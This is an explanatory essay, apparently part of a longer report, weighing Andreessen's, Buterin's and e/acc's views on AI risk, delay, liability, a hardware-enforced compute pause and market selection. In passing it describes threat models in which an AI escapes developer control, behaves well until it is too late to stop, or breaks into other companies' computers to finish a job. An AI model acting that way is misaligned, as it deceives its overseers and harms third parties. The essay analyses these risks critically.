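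If safety depends on people checking and correcting AI systems, the forecast also depends heavily on whether the systems improve faster than the checks. Under the original premise that lifeless things can't have goals, AI would be as safe in 2057 as in 2027, however fast it improved.

### What a year of delay costs

The manifesto's most emotional claim about AI is that slowing it down will cause deaths. Andreessen says AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He calls it "a form of murder" when someone dies because others prevented the AI that would have saved them from existing. This is a claim about AI's benefits, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much risk those benefits could justify.

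About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Imagine an AI that would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year would cost 60 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion, so raising the probability of extinction by Δr costs an average of Δr × 8 billion present lives. The two costs are equal when

Δr = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.0075

which is 0.75 percentage points. For a delay of *T* years, and an AI that prevents a fraction *f* of all deaths, the break-even point is

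Δr = 0.0075 × *f* × *T*

A one-year delay of the perfect AI therefore saves present lives on balance if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay has to lower it by more than 7.5 points. If the AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold for a one-year delay would be 0.075 points. If it prevented only the roughly 1.2 million road deaths each year, the threshold would be 0.015 points.

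Whether a delay passes this test depends on how large one thinks the risk is to begin with. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is right, and a year's delay would remove a tenth of that risk, the delay saves 80 to 160 million present lives on average. That is more than even the perfect AI would have saved in the year. If Andreessen is right that the danger is a superstition, the same delay could cost 60 million lives and achieve nothing. (A badly designed delay could even raise the risk.)

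Hinton and Andreessen could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about delay, because they would assume different values for how much delay reduces risk. We can't work out that value from the number of lives AI could save. Andreessen's charge of murder works only if he has already shown that the risk is very small, and for that he relies on the premise that AI is a tool.

The calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later, and counting them makes extinction much worse. It counts lives rather than years of life, although many of the people who die in a given year are old and would have had few years left unless the AI also cured ageing. It also assumes that the AI starts saving everyone immediately.

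Andreessen doesn't accept that last assumption. The summary of *Beyond P(doom)*, his June 2026 conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS, lists regulation, policy choices and infrastructure among the biggest barriers to progress. If hospitals take ten years to adopt what AI can already do, a one-year pause in training more powerful models might lead to far fewer than 60 million deaths, because doctors could keep using the existing models during the pause.

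### Optimists who make room for danger

The manifesto treats worry about technology almost as an enemy. It lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of what it describes as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. Other people who love progress don't treat worry this way.

Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, began publishing *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* in instalments in 2024. He is about as keen on growth and industry as Andreessen, but he regards safety as part of progress. Factories and aeroplanes became safer because people studied what went wrong and redesigned them. Crawford calls his attitude "solutionism", which means taking problems seriously and expecting to solve them.

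This is a better starting point for thinking about AI risk, because it gives an optimist a reason to look for problems. But engineers learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, and no one could learn from an accident that kills everyone. A solutionist would therefore have to find the most serious problems with AI in advance, or from smaller failures.

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) goes further and argues for pacing the most advanced AI on accelerationist grounds. The paper's summary, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying meaning that people who rush make mistakes and lose more time than they gained.

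Andreessen's example of nuclear power lends this some support. He regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear power plants that Richard Nixon wanted by 2000, and he blames the precautionary principle, which holds that a technology should be held back until it is known to be safe. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also turned many people against nuclear power. Someone who wants as much AI as possible by 2040 therefore has good reason to prevent an accident in 2027 that could turn people against AI.

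### What Andreessen and his firm say now

On 6 April 2026 Andreessen posted "AGI is already here" on X, according to Analytics Drift's *Marc Andreessen Says AGI Is Already Here*. In May he told Rogan that AI had crossed the AGI threshold about three months earlier. He was referring to models such as GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0, which he considers "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026). ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* notes that he didn't appeal to a scientific definition or industry consensus.

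Andreessen doesn't seem to think transformative AI, defined by its effects on the economy and society, has fully arrived. He argues in *Beyond P(doom)* that the largest impacts are still to come. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, he explains why AI is the largest technological shift he has experienced and why the market still feels early.

The fear was mostly about systems far more capable than the people overseeing them. Going by his date, AGI has apparently come and we are all still here, but we can learn little about such systems from a model that is as smart as a person and that its owners can still correct.

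In April 2026, Andreessen argued in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* that utopians and doomers both overestimate how quickly change will come in a messy world of 8 billion people. This may be a better reason for calm than anything in the June essay, because laws, habits and professional bodies slow most new technologies and will probably slow AI too.

However, the argument is about how fast AI spreads, not how fast it improves. An AI company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for schools and hospitals to adopt them. The argument also fits poorly with the manifesto, which predicts an "intelligence takeoff" that will expand our abilities to unimagined heights.

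Andreessen seems not to have changed his mind about catastrophe. In January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation in which he argues that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. In June, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he argued that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. This is a reasonable reply to worries about jobs, but losing control of an AI is a different kind of problem.

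Marc Andreessen argued against slowing AI down in 2023 on the grounds that AI, unlike plutonium, is "math and code", that anyone can learn to build it from free online courses, and that only a world government monitoring every computer could stop it. This is broadly true of small models. But training the largest ones takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide, so a government limiting only those models would have far fewer places to monitor.

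He also distrusted people in the industry who sounded the alarm, suggesting that they were boasting about the importance of their work, that someone was paying them to be afraid, or that they had joined a cult. Senior people in the industry still give such warnings. Common Dreams reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has said that people could lose control of a self-improving AI and that the industry needs to leave its "default path". Nobody is paying Wang to be afraid, so that explanation doesn't fit him, though he could still be boasting about the importance of his work.

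Andreessen's opinion of such warnings matters more than it did in 2023. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile published by Spider's Web, cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress make his firm their first call before doing anything that affects AI. A former official said the firm's chief lobbyist can in practice veto proposed rules, which the White House denies. The profile also cites a New York Times finding that the firm and its two founders are the largest disclosed donors of the current election cycle, having given more than $115 million.

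The firm supports some regulation. In its recommendations for the national AI Action Plan, a16z argued that the federal government should lead on AI while states police harmful conduct. Its later proposals to Congress would let states enforce their own laws against harmful uses of AI in areas such as consumer protection and children's safety, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*.

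Laws against harmful uses make sense if the harm begins when a person misuses the tool. But an AI could also escape its developers' control during training or testing, before it has any users, and such laws would do little to prevent that.

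## Defensive acceleration: speeding up protection first

Unlike Andreessen, Vitalik Buterin takes seriously the danger that an AI could escape its developers' control and kill everyone. He still calls himself a techno-optimist. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (27 November 2023), he argues that people should hurry to build technologies that protect them and be far more careful with superintelligence.

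Buterin's view of delay is much like Andreessen's. His evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are all visible as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are much larger than any of them. Buterin concludes that even a decade of delay would mean losing enormous benefits, and says that when he does support delay, he does so "with a heavy heart".

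AI is the main exception to Buterin's optimism about technology. People who dismiss AI risk usually compare AI to the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane, which pessimists wrongly opposed. Buterin compares it to the much rarer cases in which one kind of creature overtook another, as when humans surpassed monkeys and became dominant. He thinks AI is a new type of mind that could become the planet's "apex species".

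He also accepts the argument from instrumental convergence. He writes that a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic would leave some islands of civilisation, but a superintelligence that turned against us might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He admits that this is speculative, but says it deserves some worry because the argument has survived over a decade of scrutiny. That is some evidence for it, though an argument can also survive scrutiny because nobody has been able to test it.

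Buterin isn't sure he would like the future even if AI never hurt anyone. When he asked people for a depiction of a world with superintelligence that they would want to live in, most named Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs called Minds keep humans very comfortable and make the important decisions. He thinks the humans in those books are pets. He also doesn't expect humans to stay in command of a superintelligence, which he compares to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a release. If humans permanently became pets, that would be a catastrophe in the sense used here, even if their lives were pleasant.

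### Why profit is a poor guide

Buterin says that "maximize profit" will not automatically find the right technologies. One reason is that protection often helps people who don't pay for it. Suppose an air filter costs a restaurant $1,000 a year. It saves the owner $600 in sick days and saves $3,000 for the customers and everyone they would have infected. The filter is well worth buying, but an owner who looks only at profit won't buy it.

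Buterin's historical evidence is about pollution. A great smog covered London in 1952, and the city's air had been even worse in the late nineteenth century, but it is much cleaner now. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate, engineering work, and research funded by companies and governments. Buterin concludes that one version of our technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, but only if people make that happen. He explicitly denies that a "techno-capital machine", a favourite phrase of accelerationists, solved these problems.

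The ozone layer is good evidence against relying on markets alone. No company could have made money by repairing it, and the treaty to protect it came from governments. A defender of growth and markets could reply that growth made people rich enough to care about clean air and that markets supplied the better products, and both points are partly true.

Past success with environmental problems is weaker evidence that we will solve the problem of AI. Londoners breathed bad air for generations before they fixed it, but the victims of a hostile superintelligence would not survive to fix the problem. The Montreal Protocol is also an odd precedent for someone who distrusts central control, because it worked by restricting what people could make.

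In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that Buterin's essay combines ideas that people often think are in tension, and doesn't reduce to "stop", "go faster" or "maximize profit". That makes d/acc harder to summarise than its rivals. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, the episode page for Buterin's 2026 debate with Verdon, describes d/acc as accelerating "more carefully", which leaves out the main point that Buterin wants some technologies to advance much faster than they do now.

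### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides protective technology into physical and digital defence. Physical defence is either large-scale, against things like bombs and blockades, or small-scale, against germs. He divides digital defence by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where they can, such as someone emptying your bank account, and info defence covers cases where they often can't, such as someone spreading a dubious claim about an election.

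For large-scale defence, he prefers sturdy infrastructure to missile shields because he expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded. A small dish sends its signal to a satellite, which can pass it to a ground station in another country, so destroying the local cables and masts doesn't cut the user off. The example fits slightly awkwardly with his support for decentralisation, since a single company can switch the service off.

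Buterin wants vaccines, tests and, above all, cleaner indoor air to protect people from germs. An air filter's fibres trap the tiny droplets that carry a virus, and it works before anyone knows which virus it is. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of his follow-up essay "d/acc: one year later", Buterin (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042 that dies out because filters had already slowed it and 60% of people followed basic precautions.

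The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. The outbreak still grows. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent two-thirds of the infections they would have passed on, the number becomes

1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.9

and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure is enough alone, and nobody has to lock down a city. (Filters would do little against a germ that spreads through food or water.)

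In cyber defence, Buterin's speciality is the zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Many passports contain a chip with a digital signature, a number that only the government could have produced and anyone can check. Your phone can use this signature to prove that you hold a valid passport from a certain country, and a website can check the proof without learning who you are. The phone can also combine the passport and the website's name into a code that is always the same for that pair, so the website will detect an attempt to open a second account. This would make it much harder for one person, or one AI, to pose as 10,000 citizens. Buterin looks to more secure chips, operating systems and browsers to stop attacks that these proofs would not prevent, such as breaking into a power station.

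His favourite info defence is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. The system shows notes that people with different politics find helpful, and not simply the most popular ones. It predicts how a user *u* will rate a note *n* with a formula that is roughly

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user is and i_n is how helpful the note is to everybody. The last term covers partisanship. The software uses past ratings to place each user and each note on a scale, and users tend to like notes on their own side.

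Suppose 90 raters are on the left and 10 are on the right. Every left-wing rater likes note A and no right-wing rater does, while 80% of each group likes note B. Note A would win a simple vote by 90 to 80. But the formula attributes A's popularity mostly to partisanship and gives B the higher i_n, so readers see B. This is a clever way to find common ground without appointing a censor, but it would work less well against an AI that could persuade both sides of the same falsehood.

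### Why he ties defence to freedom

Buterin wants people to be protected without depending on a powerful authority, and he thinks these two goals help each other. If attacking is easy, people need a protector strong enough to stop every attacker, and that protector may never give up its power. Making defense easier lets people manage without one. For example, a more secure internet gives police less reason to spy on everybody to catch a few hackers, and faster vaccines reduce the pressure to punish people for spreading a disease.

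He finds the same pattern in geography. Switzerland's mountains make it hard to invade, and it devolves much of its power to its cantons. The uplands of Southeast Asia, which scholars call Zomia, sheltered people who lived without a state, while the open steppes of Eurasia favoured conquerors.

These examples suggest the idea but don't prove it, since Afghanistan is mountainous too. Castles are a stronger counterexample, because they were excellent defences and also helped lords dominate the people outside them. Buterin acknowledged this in 2025, saying he wants defence to resemble Switzerland rather than feudal castles. Who owns the defence evidently matters as much as its strength, which is why he insists on open-source designs that anyone can copy.

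AI makes Buterin more anxious about central power. A Chinese proverb says that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even the worst emperors had to rely on officials who might be lazy, distant or kind. AI could remove that limit on power, because a dictator with a robot army wouldn't need to persuade any soldiers. Buterin reasons that if OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees, an elite of 500 might one day control a whole country.

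The idea of choosing which technologies come first is older than d/acc. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development and recommended delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Buterin credits the idea to effective altruist literature and cites a 2022 account of it by Oxford researchers.

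Buterin adds the condition that protective technology should not centralise power. Under the older principle, a worldwide surveillance system could count as protective if it stopped people from making plagues at home. Bostrom himself later described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that records them constantly and lets machines watch for trouble. Buterin's 2025 essay uses this as an example of defence without decentralisation. He objects that danger often comes from the centre, and points out that several governments funded the risky virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic.

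The older principle was also mainly advice for governments and funders, while Buterin is talking to people who like to build things. He told 80,000 Hours that an argument can change what people choose to build without any change in the law. He thinks the usual message to AI developers, that they should just stop, gives them nothing to do, whereas e/acc tells them they are already heroes.

### What he proposes for superintelligence

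Air filters will not stop a superintelligence, which Buterin called the elephant in the room in 2023. Many people who fear superintelligence want an international body to build it or to stop others from building it. Buterin doubted that the public would trust any such body, and tested this with nine small polls on social media. In each, people chose between a single group monopolising advanced AI and a ten-year delay for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. This is a little surprising because his followers, though not a random sample, include many people who dislike being told to slow down.

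He himself hoped that humans would become superintelligent. People would first use AI as a tool that they constantly correct, like an artist who uses it to redraw part of a picture twenty times. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it, would then shorten the feedback loop between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Much later, people might upload their minds to computers. Human judgment would stay involved at every stage, which he thinks would make it harder for an AI to do something nobody wanted.

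Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought this was a false hope. If you want to fly from New York to London as fast as possible, he said, you don't build the plane around a bird, because the bird would slow it down and competition would force people to drop it. Buterin answered that flight is easy to define and intelligence isn't, and that developers already build AI out of birds, in a sense, by training it on human writing. This explains why human minds might be useful for a while, but not why they would stay useful to a machine that had already learned from them. Buterin granted that competition might eventually favour minds that were less and less conscious.

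Wiblin also suspected that brain-computer interfaces would arrive too late. Other people concerned about AI safety made the same complaint about d/acc as a whole. They said all these defences would be wonderful if we had fifty years to prepare, but we may have only three years until AGI and another three until superintelligence. In January 2025 Buterin called this the most compelling objection to his essay. He conceded that he had only vaguely urged people not to build risky forms of superintelligence, and set out what he would support if the danger was high and the timeline as short as five years.

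### Making someone pay

Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation because it tends to be designed around current technology. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that an advanced model had cost only about $6 million to train. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which Buterin considered the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

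His milder proposal is liability, which means that people can sue whoever causes them harm. Buterin considers three groups who might have to pay:

- Users decide what an AI does. If they have to pay for the harm, they have a reason to choose AI that keeps checking with them, over AI that acts on its own.
- Deployers offer AI to users as a service. They are easier to find than an anonymous user and usually have more money.
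- Developers build the models. They have a lot of influence over how safe a model is, though they can't foresee every use of one that other people have modified.

He also suggests a more unusual target for liability, the owner of any device that an AI takes over while doing something catastrophic. If an AI used a hospital's unprotected servers to help attack a power grid, the hospital would pay part of the damages. This would give nearly everyone who owns a computer a reason to secure it, which is the kind of defence d/acc is meant to encourage, though it seems harsh on the hospital, which is also a victim.

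Liability works badly for the largest disasters. If an accident with probability *p* would do damage *H*, the company responsible, with assets *A*, can expect to pay at most *p* × min(*H*, *A*). A company worth $1 billion that risks $100 billion of damage would pay at most 1% of it, and after human extinction it would pay nothing. The threat of lawsuits could still make small accidents rarer and encourage people to adopt better defences, but, as Buterin acknowledges, it would do nothing about armies.

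### The soft pause

If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want governments to prepare a way to switch off enough AI hardware to cut the world's available computing power by "~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period", as Windows Central quotes him. He thinks people could do a great deal in that time because "a year of 'wartime mode' can easily be worth a hundred years of work" done in complacency. That is surely optimistic, although the Covid vaccines did arrive within a year.

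In the most interesting version, makers of industrial AI hardware would add a secure chip that needs fresh permission every week. Three international institutions, at least one of them with no military ties, would each cryptographically sign a message allowing the hardware to run, and the chip would stop the machine if any of the three signatures was missing. The message wouldn't name a particular machine, so the institutions could not keep one army's computers running without keeping everyone's running. Laptops and phones would not need permission.

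The hardware stops by default, so any one of the three institutions can start a pause by withholding its signature, without having to prove anything. This allows a pause even if the other two have a reason to ignore a warning, but a government that controlled one institution could also halt AI everywhere.

Buterin says the time to use the pause is when an AI close to superintelligence begins to do things that could lead to catastrophic harm. He doesn't specify a test result, model size or amount of damage that would trigger it. This is a serious gap, because a capable AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it, and people who profit from AI can always call a warning premature. He had already told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows whether there will be a fire alarm for AGI.

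If the world's computing power had been doubling every year, such a pause would return it to its level of roughly three to seven years earlier. A 90% cut undoes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, and a 99% cut undoes about 6.6. Developers would keep everything they had learned in those years, so AI itself would not go back that far. Researchers trying to make AI safe would also have much less computing power.

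One critic called the idea naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it was daunting but thought it easier than other kinds of pause because the hardware enforces it and people make the important decisions before the dangerous period begins. Deciding early helps because governments will find it easier to agree on a button while nobody expects to press it soon. They would still have to inspect the chips, and a country with its own chip factories could secretly leave out the lock.

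The pause is also the most centralised measure in d/acc. Buterin defends it as narrow, and he prefers it to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race ahead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin says that if we must limit anyone, we should limit everyone equally. He regards both liability and the pause as stopgaps because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, and the defences would have to be ready by then.

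### His dates and probabilities

Buterin has been fairly consistent about the risk and deliberately vague about the date.

| When | Arrival date | Chance of a terrible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No date in the November essay | About 10%, as 80,000 Hours put it to him later |
| 2024 | Some weight on 5 years, some on 50, some on 500 | 9%, or maybe 8% |
| January 2025 | Superintelligence in 5 years or in 50 | No figure in the essay |

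BeInCrypto presented the forecast of three years and then three more as his own, but in the essay he attributes it to his critics. Coinlive reported that in 2026 he said delaying AGI by four years would be worthwhile, which is a preference rather than a forecast.

Buterin's 10% estimate covers outcomes "like extinction", and he did not dispute the figure when Wiblin brought it up. He gave two main reasons for lowering it in 2024. AI seemed to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, which made the most extreme five-year scenarios less likely, and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One slow year is weak evidence about the next ten, so it was sensible to lower the estimate by only a percentage point or two.

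Wiblin called an extinction risk near 10% almost "maximally inconvenient", and the arithmetic of delay supports him. If the risk is 8 or 9% and a one-year delay removes a tenth of it, the delay cuts the risk by 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points, barely above the break-even point of 0.75 for a perfect AI. A slightly lower estimate of either the risk or the share removed would make the delay not worthwhile. The decision is much easier for someone who puts the risk at 50% or at 0.1%.

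Buterin's vague dates also affect what he recommends. He gives weight to superintelligence arriving in five years and to it taking fifty, so he supports both work on brain-computer interfaces and a pause. Someone certain of five years would spend little on the interfaces, and someone certain of fifty might not bother with a pause. Buterin adds that the slow projects are worth starting even if time is short, because they would give a pause a purpose.

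### What d/acc has paid for and built

Some of the funding for defensive acceleration predates the term. In 2021 Buterin received a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. The money helped to fund CryptoRelief, which worked on Covid in India, and Balvi, which backs speculative projects against airborne disease. Balvi requires the projects it funds to be open source. These projects have included the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax, very cheap tests, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of an epidemic.

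Others took up the idea after the 2023 essay. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, opened a programme for defensive companies in 2024. 80,000 Hours reported that the programme paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. In November 2024, Ethereum's developer conference, Devcon, held a one-day d/acc summit. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) brought Buterin together with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. The summit's subjects included biological defence, computer security, brain technology and longevity.

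Buterin has also spent years on the problem of the restaurant's air filter, that is, how to pay for things that benefit people who don't buy them. He helped to develop quadratic funding, in which a shared pot tops up small donations. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project should receive

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project gets $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. If the pot is too small, every project gets proportionally less. The formula rewards broad support, but Buterin accepts the criticism that it can turn into a popularity contest, where the dull software that everything else depends on tends to lose.

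His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Anyone can then enter an AI model to answer the questions the jurors didn't have time for, and the organisers give the most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. He prefers narrow questions because people answer broad ones poorly. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

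In January 2025 Buterin listed progress on open-source vaccines, the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity checks, and a breakthrough year for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It is hard to say how much of this progress d/acc caused. Twitter began work on Community Notes well before the movement had a name, and an American election gave people a reason to use prediction markets. Buterin also admitted that most of the leading projects in the fields he cares about, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were still proprietary. In 2024 he had told 80,000 Hours that the world could push on defensive technology fifty times harder than it does.

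## Does market and evolutionary selection protect people?

Buterin doubts that profit will lead people to the right technologies. Verdon and Andreessen trust competition much more. Verdon sees markets as a continuation of physics and evolution, and Andreessen argues that customers can leave a bad seller. Competition has given people cheap phones and hawks good eyesight, but the hawk's eyesight is bad for mice. Selection therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the qualities that win also keep people safe.

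### What the physics shows

The founders of e/acc start from Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. The Crooks theorem behind it compares a path only with its own reverse, which leaves open which of two different futures is likelier. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, tried to fill that gap. They considered a large collection of particles that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature, while an outside force that varies over time does work on it. Suppose the particles could end up in state A or state B after a given time. The result is roughly

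ln(P_A/P_B) = Δln Ω + Δln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that state, and R is the chance of running back to the starting point. Ψ is the average entropy that the particles give off as heat on the way, in units of Boltzmann's constant, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

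If A and B differ only in that Ψ is larger by 3 for A, then A is about 20 times (e³) more likely than B. The founders have this tendency in mind, but it holds only when everything else is equal. If high energy barriers on the way to A also reduce R by a factor of e¹⁰, A becomes about 1,100 times less likely than B, even though it gives off more heat.

The physicists' simplest example is a particle in the middle of three hollows in a row, with equal barriers on either side. It is equally likely to hop left or right until an outside force quickly shakes the left-hand hollow and its barrier up and down together. By their formula, if the barriers are ten times the typical thermal energy, the particle becomes about 27 times as likely to hop left, and it usually gives off extra heat when it does. Even in models this small, they found that dissipation is "sometimes, but not always" coupled to drift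 in a definite direction, because a system can also dissipate energy while cycling through the same states. They offered a plausibility argument for extending the idea to large, complicated systems.

This is serious physics, and it may help explain how order arose before anything could copy itself, but it doesn't predict how fast progress will be. England also derived a result about things that do copy themselves, which *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) summarises as a limit on their growth rate. The limit is higher for things that give off more heat and lower for things that are more durable. Because it is only an upper limit, it can't be used to predict when progress will arrive or to tell whether it has begun.

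The theory also doesn't favour states that are good for anyone. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation and applies it to increasingly large systems. The Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat, but it would do nearly the same if it were bare rock. Mercury, which is smaller but nearer the Sun, receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth, and nothing lives there. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because no known outside force does work on it. Throwing food into a black hole would also produce much more entropy than feeding it to bacteria.

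In their tenets, e/acc's founders want civilisation to turn energy into "utility" and don't value waste heat for its own sake, but the equation contains no term for utility. More dissipation doesn't reliably make even a living cell work better. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo around inside cells and runs on a fuel called ATP. As they raised the concentration of ATP from 1 to 10 millimolar, the motor gave off more and more heat, but its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. They found similar counterexamples in models of the body's daily clock and of how senses adapt to a stimulus.

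Some scientists hope for a broader law under which driven systems maximise the entropy they produce. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), which builds on this idea, calls it hypothetical and says it lacks precise experimental tests. Even if the law were confirmed, it would be about entropy, and a continent of server halls could satisfy it at least as well as a continent of people.

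### Fisher's theorem and two kinds of firm

Beff Jezos rests the case for free markets partly on Ronald Fisher's theorem, but Fisher stated it more carefully than it appears in the tenets. Fitness is roughly how fast something reproduces. The rise in mean fitness due to selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. A sunflower that grew tall because of good soil doesn't pass the soil on to its seeds, so selection can't build on that advantage.

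Fisher's theorem also covers only the part of the change in fitness that is "due to selection," and changes in the environment can undo it. Foxes may become faster in every generation and still go hungry because the rabbits have become faster as well.

Firms have no genes, but if each kind of firm keeps its own growth rate, the average obeys the simpler formula for competing designs. Suppose half the economy consists of firms that depend on people, as workers and customers, and grow by 3% a year. The other half consists of fully automated firms that sell mainly to one another and grow by 10%. Mean growth starts at 6.5%. Each rate is 3.5 points from the mean, so the variance is 0.035² = 0.001225, and mean growth rises at first by about 0.12 percentage points a year. With continuous compounding, the two kinds develop as follows:

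| Year | Share of firms that depend on people | Mean growth | Yearly rise in mean growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.5% | 0.12 points |
| 10 | 33% | 7.7% | 0.11 points |
| 25 | 15% | 9.0% | 0.06 points |
| 50 | 3% | 9.8% | 0.01 points |

The theorem holds in every row. Selection has raised the average, as the founders promise, but people have lost nearly all of their place in the economy. The last column shrinks because selection has also used up the variety that the founders want to protect from regulators. A market can therefore become uniform even without government intervention.

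Firms that depend on people still grow in this example, to about 4.5 times their original size. If the two halves of the economy were completely separate, people could live very comfortably in a small part of a much richer economy. But people can lose out when both halves need the same resources. If the supply of land is fixed and firms get it in proportion to their size, the share of land that serves people falls from half to 3%.

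People might own the automated firms, and then most of that growth would belong to them. That would be good for the owners, and perhaps for everyone else if the owners share or the state taxes them. This depends on who holds the shares and whether the law still protects their ownership, which selection among firms doesn't determine.

### When customers can correct a company

Andreessen's version of the selection premise relies on customers to guide selection. They can do this if, as with sour milk, they see the harm, the seller pays for it, and the failure is small enough for people to learn from.

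AI companies often sell something that is harder to judge. OpenAI's 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. Suppose each has one conversation a week and one conversation in a million goes terribly wrong. Then 500 people come to harm every week, but a user would wait about 19,000 years on average to have such a conversation. The company, journalists or a court could add up the cases, but a customer choosing between two chatbots has almost no evidence about which is safer.

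Even a buyer who sees the harm may not mind it if it falls on someone else. Leaded petrol made engines run better, but many of the people who breathed the lead had never bought any. Drivers kept buying it, and governments had to ban it. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish a job early might likewise please the customer who ordered the job, in which case the market rewards the harm.

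Customers and companies can also learn from a failure only if they survive it, as the aviation industry survives a plane crash. The pace of AI development determines how many rounds of correction there is time for. Market discipline therefore seems likely to work fairly well against AI that is rude, unreliable or bad at arithmetic. It gives much less protection against an AI that behaves well with customers until it is strong enough not to need them.

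### What comparative advantage guarantees

Andreessen also expects comparative advantage to keep people useful. But people might earn very little from it, as adding prices to the earlier example of contracts and menus shows.

In that example, an AI can write 100 contracts or plan 20 menus in an hour, while a person can manage one of either. If an hour of the AI's time costs $2, a contract costs 2 cents and a menu costs 10 cents. Specialising in menus, as Ricardo would advise, raises a person's earnings from 2 cents an hour to 10, but nobody can live on that.

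In general, the most that a buyer will pay for an hour of someone's work is

w = c × h/a

where c is the cost of an hour of AI, h is what the person produces in that hour, and a is what the AI produces. When AI gets cheaper or better, the ceiling comes down. Cheap AI would lower the price of many goods as well, so 10 cents might buy a great deal of legal advice. It might not buy much food, if data centres are bidding for the same land and energy.

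The best reply is that computing power may stay scarce. If the AI's owners have so many valuable uses for it that an hour of it costs $2,000, a menu is worth $100 and the person planning one earns a very good living. This could last for years. But a high price gives companies a reason to build more chips and power stations, which brings the price down, so good wages depend on demand for AI continuing to grow faster than supply. Some people will also pay extra for a human nurse or a live band, but it is hard to know how many such jobs there would be, or who could still afford to pay for them.

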